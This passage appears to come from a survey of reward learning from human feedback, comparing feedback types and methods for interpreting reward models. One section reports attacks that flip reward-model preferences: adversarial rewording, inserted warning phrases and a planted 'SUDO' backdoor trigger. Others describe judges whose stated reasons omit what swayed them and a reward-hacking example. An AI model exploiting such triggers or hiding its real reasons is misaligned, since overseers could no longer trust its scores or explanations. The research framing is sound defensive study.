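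With unlimited feedback, comparisons ranked first, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations show only the best route from each starting point. Comparisons can also rank two bad routes, or routes that start in different rooms, so they eventually reveal trade-offs that no demonstration would. Unlimited feedback is hard to collect, though, because even 1,000 trajectories can form 499,500 pairs.

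### Why stops tell so little

Suppose the owner stops the robot in the hallway, just before it would have dragged its wet mop across the carpet and wiped a table. Without discounting, the stop implies that standing still for the last two steps is at least as good as carrying them out:

2w_hallway ≥ w_carpet + w_table

where each weight is the value of one step. The inequality has no term for the vase in the next room, because the robot's planned route didn't go there. Larian and colleagues prove that this is true in general. A stop can constrain only combinations of features that occur on the robot's own trajectory, whereas a comparison could pair that trajectory with one that passes the vase. Stops on many different trajectories can cover more features, but each stop relates only the features that occurred together.

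They also prove that unlimited comparisons leave fewer possible rewards than unlimited answers of any other type they studied. Every demonstration, correction or stop implies that one trajectory is at least as good as another, so a person who has compared all trajectories has already given that information. This result requires that the comparisons include trajectories in which the robot halts and stands still, and that there be no exact ties. Demonstrating two equally good routes implies that their returns are equal, but the paper's definition of comparisons doesn't include equality.

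The claim that comparisons are strictly better depends on a further assumption, stated in the appendix, that at least one comparison provides information the other type can't. This is almost the same as assuming the conclusion, though the assumption is plausible in most environments. The paper's formula for stops also includes every possible stop, even those that would make things worse, so the result makes sense only if restricted to stops a sensible person would make.

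Stops can still be useful when they come at important moments. In a set of grids where touching lava had a weight of −8 and the other weights ranged from −2 to −0.05, stops led to better behaviour than randomly chosen comparisons did. The simulated teacher usually stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it.

The environment matters as well as the type of feedback. The robot can't learn about wet carpets from feedback given in a house without carpets. Larian and colleagues' method therefore first selects the environments that provide the most new inequalities, then the feedback within them. In environments it hadn't used for teaching, regret was zero or close to zero for every type of feedback. It needed an average of 4.9 environments for demonstrations and 8.9 for stops. However, the method requires a teacher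 who already knows the true reward and can work out which answers would be most informative.

### Choosing the next question

A learner that doesn't know the reward can estimate which question would teach it most. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the type of feedback with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward:

gain = H(r) − Σ P(c) · H(r | c)

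H(r) is the learner's current uncertainty in bits, and H(r | c) is the uncertainty that would remain after answer c. The sum weights each possible answer by the probability the learner assigns to it.

Suppose the robot gives even odds to whether the owner minds wet carpets, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. With β = 1, the robot gains an expected 0.47 bits by asking the owner to compare the three-tile detour with the four-tile route across the carpet. It gains nothing from a comparison of the three-tile and two-tile detours, because neither touches the carpet and the owner would answer the same way whether or not they mind wet carpets. If β were 0.1, the expected gain from the first question would be only 0.01 bits.

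Jeon and colleagues note that the learner can also consider the demands of giving feedback, such as the person's time. One way is to divide the information gained by the time required. If the comparison takes ten seconds, and a demonstration would provide 0.8 bits in a minute, the comparison provides over three times as much information per second. Neither Jeon and colleagues nor Ghosal and colleagues included such demands in their experiments.

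### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

In simulated grids, Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose between demonstrations and comparisons for ten rounds. Each round, it picked the type it estimated would leave fewer candidate rewards. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, but comparisons were better once the learner had a rough estimate of what the person wanted. Using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. The learner's estimates used the average result for demonstrations and the worst result for comparisons, which slightly favoured demonstrations.

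This order makes sense if people answer without errors, as they did in these simulations. The first demonstration eliminates many rewards at once, but later ones often show routes that the robot could already predict. A comparison can then target a trade-off that is still unclear.

Researchers were already using the same order as a rule of thumb, for example in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. According to Baur and colleagues, most work that combines types of feedback uses only demonstrations and comparisons, with demonstrations mainly as a starting point. But Ghosal and colleagues warn against following the rule automatically, because comparisons may be the better choice from the start if people find demonstrations difficult.

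The later comparisons can also focus on whatever the earlier feedback left unclear. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks about the features it is still unsure of and explains which features the person should pay attention to. In simulation, choosing questions this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped significantly, and they worked better together. However, drawing attention to a feature could make it seem more important than the person thinks it is.

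### The type a person picks is evidence too

When the person, and not the robot, chooses the type of feedback, the "meta-choice" model of Jeon and colleagues gives the probability of type i as

P(type i | r) = exp(β₀ Rᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the average return of the trajectories that would result from using type i. The coefficient β₀ describes how well the person chooses between types, which may differ from how well they use any one of them.

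Suppose the robot is about to cross the carpet. The owner can stop it, for a return of 1, or push it onto another path that passes close to a vase. Pushing it returns 3 if the owner doesn't mind the robot being near the vase and −2 if they do. The owner stops it. With β₀ = 1, the probability of choosing the stop is 0.95 if they mind and 0.12 if they don't, so the robot's belief that they mind rises from 50% to 89%. If the robot had considered only stopping and carrying on, it would have learned nothing about the vase.

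In simulated grids with lava, a learner that took into account the simulated person's choice of feedback type had lower regret than one that ignored it. For example, when every possible correction led through lava, stopping the robot was strong evidence that lava was bad. When the person chose a correction even though stopping was possible, that choice showed that reaching the goal was important. The learner's advantage grew as the simulated person became better at choosing between types.

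The method can also mislead the learner. When the simulated person chose between feedback types at random (β₀ = 0), a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate became confident in the wrong rewards, and regret was high. When the person did choose deliberately, misjudging how well they chose caused much less harm. A real owner might press the stop button because it is closest, or because the robot's arm is too heavy to push. Jeon and colleagues note that the formula could include effort, and suggest ignoring which type people chose when they seem to be bad at choosing.

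### Why the rankings differ

These studies rank the types differently, partly because they answer different questions.

| Study | Errors in the feedback | What it measured | Most useful type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Varied | Information from the best question of each type | Demonstrations if people are reliable, comparisons if not |
| Jeon and colleagues | None | Rewards eliminated and regret over ten chosen questions | Demonstrations early, comparisons later |
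| Larian and colleagues | None | Share of possible rewards left | Demonstrations for up to 20 random queries, comparisons if unlimited |
| Metz, Geiszl and colleagues | None, then similar noise for all types | Performance of the trained policy | Usually descriptions, but it varied by task |

The studies conflict most clearly on small amounts of feedback, where demonstrations did best for Larian and colleagues but comparisons still worked well for Metz, Geiszl and colleagues. The two groups interpreted demonstrations differently. Larian's group assumed that a demonstration is at least as good as every alternative, while Metz's group assumed only that it is better than random behaviour, which is a much weaker assumption. They also defined small amounts differently, as Larian's group tested up to 20 queries and Metz's group started from datasets of 10,000.

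The measures can also give different results for a single answer. If the robot already avoids wet carpets, learning that the owner values a wet carpet at −100 rather than −50 eliminates many possible rewards but probably won't change the robot's route. Learning whether the owner minds the robot passing near the vase might eliminate fewer rewards but change the route every day. Regret and policy performance reflect this difference, but they also depend on the test environments and on how well the policy was trained.

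Counting answers also favours demonstrations, because one demonstration counts the same as one comparison even if it takes six times as long. A fairer test would give each type of feedback the same amount of human time and estimate β from the mistakes people actually make. None of these four studies did both.

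## How far feedback and learned rewards can be interpreted

"Interpretability" here covers both whether the learner can infer what a person meant and whether a person can tell what the reward model has learned. Even when a type of feedback rules out many possible rewards, the robot's owner may still be unable to tell what the robot has learned.

Feedback can be easy to interpret even when the reward learned from it is not, and the reverse can also happen. A learner might correctly interpret "I didn't like that route because the mop was dripping", then use it to adjust millions of network parameters that nobody can read. In contrast, a choice between a large red box and a small blue one doesn't show the learner whether size or colour mattered, but if the learned reward is a weighted sum of those two features, anyone can see how much weight colour received.

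| Type | What the learner can tell about the reason | What a person can read in the usual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Nothing | Whether a score means likely approval |
| Comparison | Nothing | Only which behaviour scores higher |
| E-stop | Nothing, though the timing is a clue | Only which behaviour is worse than halting |
| Importance label | Which part or feature mattered, but not whether it was good or bad | The weight on the named feature, if the model has one |
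| Natural language | A reason in words, which still needs interpreting | The model's own reasons, if it writes any |
| Similarity query | That two behaviours share something that matters | Distances between behaviours, with no names for the features |
| Feature trace | Which feature the person has in mind, but not its value to them | One number that should rise and fall with the feature |

The last column depends heavily on the choice of model, and researchers have tried several kinds that are easier to read.

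### Weights on named features

A weighted sum of named features is the easiest reward to check. If the household robot's model assigns 1 to a clean tile and −5 to a wet carpet, the owner can compare both numbers with their wishes. A weight's size depends on the units, though, since −2 per metre is the same as −0.02 per centimetre. And if every large box in the training data was red, a large weight on colour shows what the model rewards but isn't evidence that anyone likes red.

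It is hard to list everything that matters in a chatbot answer, so Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added named features to an ordinary language model instead of replacing it. Their reward is

R̂ = w·h + φ·f + an interaction between h and f

where h is the network's internal description of the prompt and answer, and f contains the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's.

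They tested ten models on a public dataset of chatbot comparisons and measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen preferred answer scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Adding all four features raised the best model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. When each feature was added alone, the refusal indicator raised it to 0.76, length to 0.77, similarity to 0.79 and toxicity to 0.80.

These gains are puzzling because the features barely differ between preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and their similarity scores were almost identical. The refusal indicator flagged about 72–73% of both groups, which suggests that it also flags many answers that aren't refusals. Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement to interactions between features. They may be right, but such interactions make the model harder to interpret, because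 the effect of toxicity then depends on h, which nobody can interpret directly.

They also used two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, to estimate how much each word contributed to a score. In one pair, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred answer suggests deep breaths and mindfulness, and the rejected one expresses pleasure that the user is enjoying alcohol. SHAP gave "alcohol" the largest positive contribution to the preferred answer (0.72), followed by "mindfulness" and "using" (0.29 each), though it seems unlikely that "using" matters as much as "mindfulness". In the rejected answer, "enjoying" and "drink" had small positive weights in LIME but negative ones in SHAP.

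The paper's bias analysis compares the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset, so it can show what people's choices correlate with, but not what biases the trained model has.

### Rewards written as code

A reward can also be a short program. In 2024, two groups had language models write one from a description of the task: Ma and others, who developed Eureka, and Xie and others, who developed Text2Reward. For the household robot, the program might begin as

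reward = 1.0 × newly_cleaned_tiles − 0.1 × seconds_elapsed

If the robot then soaks the carpet and the owner complains, the language model can add "− 5.0 × carpet_is_wet". Anyone who reads code can see how the model translated the complaint, and can correct the number or delete the line. A neural network trained on the same complaint would have no such line to read or edit.

Eureka gives GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and prompts it for several candidate rewards. It trains a policy on each, then gives GPT-4 a record of how the separate terms of the best reward changed during training, so that GPT-4 can revise the reward. People can add comments. Eureka's rewards worked better than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. In Text2Reward, a person watches the trained robot and describes what went wrong, and the language model rewrites the reward code. Text2Reward's programs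 matched or beat expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, measured by success and speed of learning.

A reward written as readable code can still lead to behaviour its author didn't predict. For example, a robot rewarded for "newly_cleaned_tiles" could earn extra reward by dirtying tiles and cleaning them again. Hand-written rewards have long had this problem, although revising reward code is now much quicker.

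The program also needs variables. A simulator can supply "carpet_is_wet", but a real robot has to estimate it from a camera, probably with a neural network that nobody can interpret. DrEureka, a follow-up by Ma and others, moved the method from simulation to a real four-legged robot and included an instruction to write rewards that kept the robot's movements safe.

### Splitting a network into features

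Saliency maps are less useful for a chatbot's reward model than for a robot's, so researchers often look for features inside the network. Each layer represents the text as a list of numbers called activations, but a single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that separates them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet, describes an SAE as approximating the activations x with a sum of features from a large pool, only a few of which are active at once. Training minimises

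L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction and zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The second term penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most and looks for a common theme.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built these features into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, cuts a language model off halfway, passes its activations through an SAE and adds up the results:

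R̂ = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The weights wᵢ come from ordinary comparisons. GPT-4o named one feature "calculations and programming" (weight +0.00080), another "ethical considerations" (+0.00071) and a third "harmful actions and advice" (−0.00088). At a strength of 100, the third feature lowers the score by 0.088.

To test whether a feature did what its name implied, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, and other scores hardly changed. SARM's readable features didn't make it less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a larger conventional model. Replacing the SAE with an untrained layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

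The feature names are less trustworthy than the sum. For example, one of the passages that activated "ethical considerations" was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature that rewards stock closing lines would be a bias, and it would be hard to notice from the label. Also, a score with up to 192 terms can be inspected, but it isn't a short explanation.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how easily a plausible label for a feature can be wrong. They trained an SAE on a language model's activations from high-reward and low-reward reasoning. Its features separated the two groups well, but they mostly reflected whether the solution was finished, so labeling them as features of good reasoning would have been a mistake. The experiment used a language model, but the same mistake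 is possible with a reward model. *SAFER* (2025), for example, selects a reward model's features by how relevant to safety they appear to be.

### Finding unstable preferences

SAEs can also help to detect and repair errors that nobody has named. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from May 2026, examines reward models that reverse a correct preference when the wording changes but the meaning supposedly doesn't. The researchers tried three kinds of change on four reward models:

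- GPT-4o reworded the parts of both answers that most affected the score, for up to 15 rounds, until the preference flipped.
- A program added a warning such as "This response may be harmful" to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one.
- A program inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt. This applied only to a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when it saw that word.

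On a dataset of harmlessness comparisons, rewording reversed 31% to 53% of the correct preferences, depending on the model. The added phrases reversed 27% to 76%, and the trigger word reversed 92.5%. One of the reworded examples is the pair about alcohol that Oprea and Bâra analysed. The better answer still recommended deep breathing and mindfulness, but the reward model now scored it below the worse one. The two papers used different reward models, so this doesn't contradict the word scores, but it shows that a list of influential words may be little help in predicting how a reward model will score a slightly different text.

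These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, not from ordinary rewording. The changes aren't always neutral, since a person might also prefer an answer without a warning that it could be harmful.

The researchers then trained a classifier to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones. For one of the models, it detected rewording with 50.9% accuracy using the raw activations and 94.6% using SAE features. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, accuracy with SAE features fell to 72.5%, so the classifier had probably learned GPT-4o's style to some extent. A comparison with rewordings that left the preference unchanged would help separate style from instability.

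To repair the preferences, they suppressed the 200 features that the changes had raised most. They also tried a learned correction, which adds a weighted sum of all the SAE features to the score. The table gives the share of reversed preferences that each method restored in the model with the trigger word.

| Change | 200 random features suppressed | 200 selected features suppressed | Learned correction |
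|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 34.8% | 35.4% | 26.6% |
| Added phrases | 27.0% | 50.4% | 92.0% |
| Trigger word | 14.1% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

The selected features clearly matter for the trigger word, but for rewording they did no better than random ones. The rewording stopped as soon as the preference flipped. That would leave many pairs close to a tie, so almost any disturbance could flip some of them back. The study doesn't name individual features, so it is better evidence that SAEs can help repair a reward model than that people can interpret one.

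### Contributions and causes

Another way to inspect a reward model is to measure how much each of its parts adds to the score. The score is usually a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, which are a sum of contributions from every earlier part of the network. In *reward-lens*, a software library for this kind of analysis, Nadaf (2026) compared each part's contribution with how much the score changed when he replaced that part's activations for the preferred answer with those for the rejected one.

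The two measures didn't agree. Their average rank correlation across 64 parts was −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in another. In one example, the last layer contributed the most, but replacing the first layer's activations had the largest effect. Other parts can compensate for a change in one late part, but everything after the first layer depends on it.

Nadaf used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations are unreliable. The experiment also doesn't identify the model's actual reasons, since swapping the first layer's activations is almost like swapping the text. Still, a chart of contributions clearly can't replace changing something and seeing what happens.

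### Reasons that match a person's

Generative reward models seem to avoid these difficulties by writing out their reasons. Researchers can test those reasons by comparing them with a person's reasons, or by checking whether they influence the model's verdict.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the first kind of comparison in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They broke annotators' explanations into separate points and counted how many of these points a model included among its five main reasons. The best of 19 leading models included only about 40% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower.

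In one case, a user asked for adverts of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly preferred the second of two sets. The smaller model praised that set's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. It missed all four of the annotator's points, including that the first set left out the product's name, while the larger model found three of them.

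A model's reasons matter even when its choice is right, because a model that relies on headings will fail when a heading is false. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that comparing a model's reasons with reference explanations helped predict the results of later chatbot training better than accuracy alone. But a match doesn't show that the model chose an answer for the reason it gave.

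### Reasons that produce the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the evidence that determined the judgment, and *rationalized* if it is persuasive but cites features that didn't determine the judgment. A simple test is to change something irrelevant and check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the change.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) had language models judge chatbot answers labelled as new (2025) or old (1950), or as written by a human, a language model or an unknown author. The models consistently favoured answers labelled as new or human-written, but their written justifications never mentioned the labels.

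*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because an explanation may leave out one influence and be right about the others. Checking for a mention is also imprecise, because a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. When the researchers used a language model to decide whether the reasoning credited the hint, it agreed with human annotators 80% of the time. The objection is a fair defence of the reasons a judge does give, but a developer reading those reasons would still not learn that a date could change the verdict.

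Other evidence shows that a judge's reasoning can influence its verdict. The judge in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses its reasoning into internal activations, which people can't read, instead of words. For 398 pairs of answers, the researchers changed one criterion in the judge's instructions to favour a particular answer. They then restored the original instructions but inserted the reasoning the judge had produced under the changed ones. This raised the log-odds of the favoured answer by 2.75 on average, enough to move an undecided judge from a 50% to a 94% chance of choosing it.

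If a reward model outputs only a score, a separate language model can generate an explanation for it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations by editing answers. If the explanation is that the better answer gives a concrete example, then adding an example to the worse answer should raise its score, and removing the example from the better answer should lower its score. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. Smaller models trained on the results of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. Some failures may come from the edits, which can change more than the intended feature.

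People's explanations can also misstate what influenced their judgments, as in Wu's experiment with swapped answers, though the home buyers studied by Morris and colleagues reported their reasons fairly accurately. A reward model's critique could therefore match an annotator's perfectly while giving a reason that influenced neither the model's score nor the annotator's judgment.

### Richer feedback or a more readable model?

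Richer feedback mainly helps the learner. Whether people can interpret the resulting reward depends more on the model than on the feedback. SARM's scores divide into features that people can inspect, even though it learned from plain comparisons. WildReward learned from users' own words, but people can't see the reasons behind its scores.

The feedback still affects whether a model's reasons resemble people's. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for matching human reasons as well as choosing the right answer, the share of human points it recovered rose from 25% to 37%, whereas training on the choices alone lowered it. Developers can also check a model against importance labels and comments. If annotators say they chose an answer for its accuracy, but the largest term in its score is for a polite closing line, something has gone wrong that comparisons alone would not have revealed.

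None of these studies varied both the feedback and the type of model. A direct test would be to train several types of reward model on the same comparisons, with and without the reasons people gave for their choices, then have people inspect each model and predict which of two new answers it would score higher.
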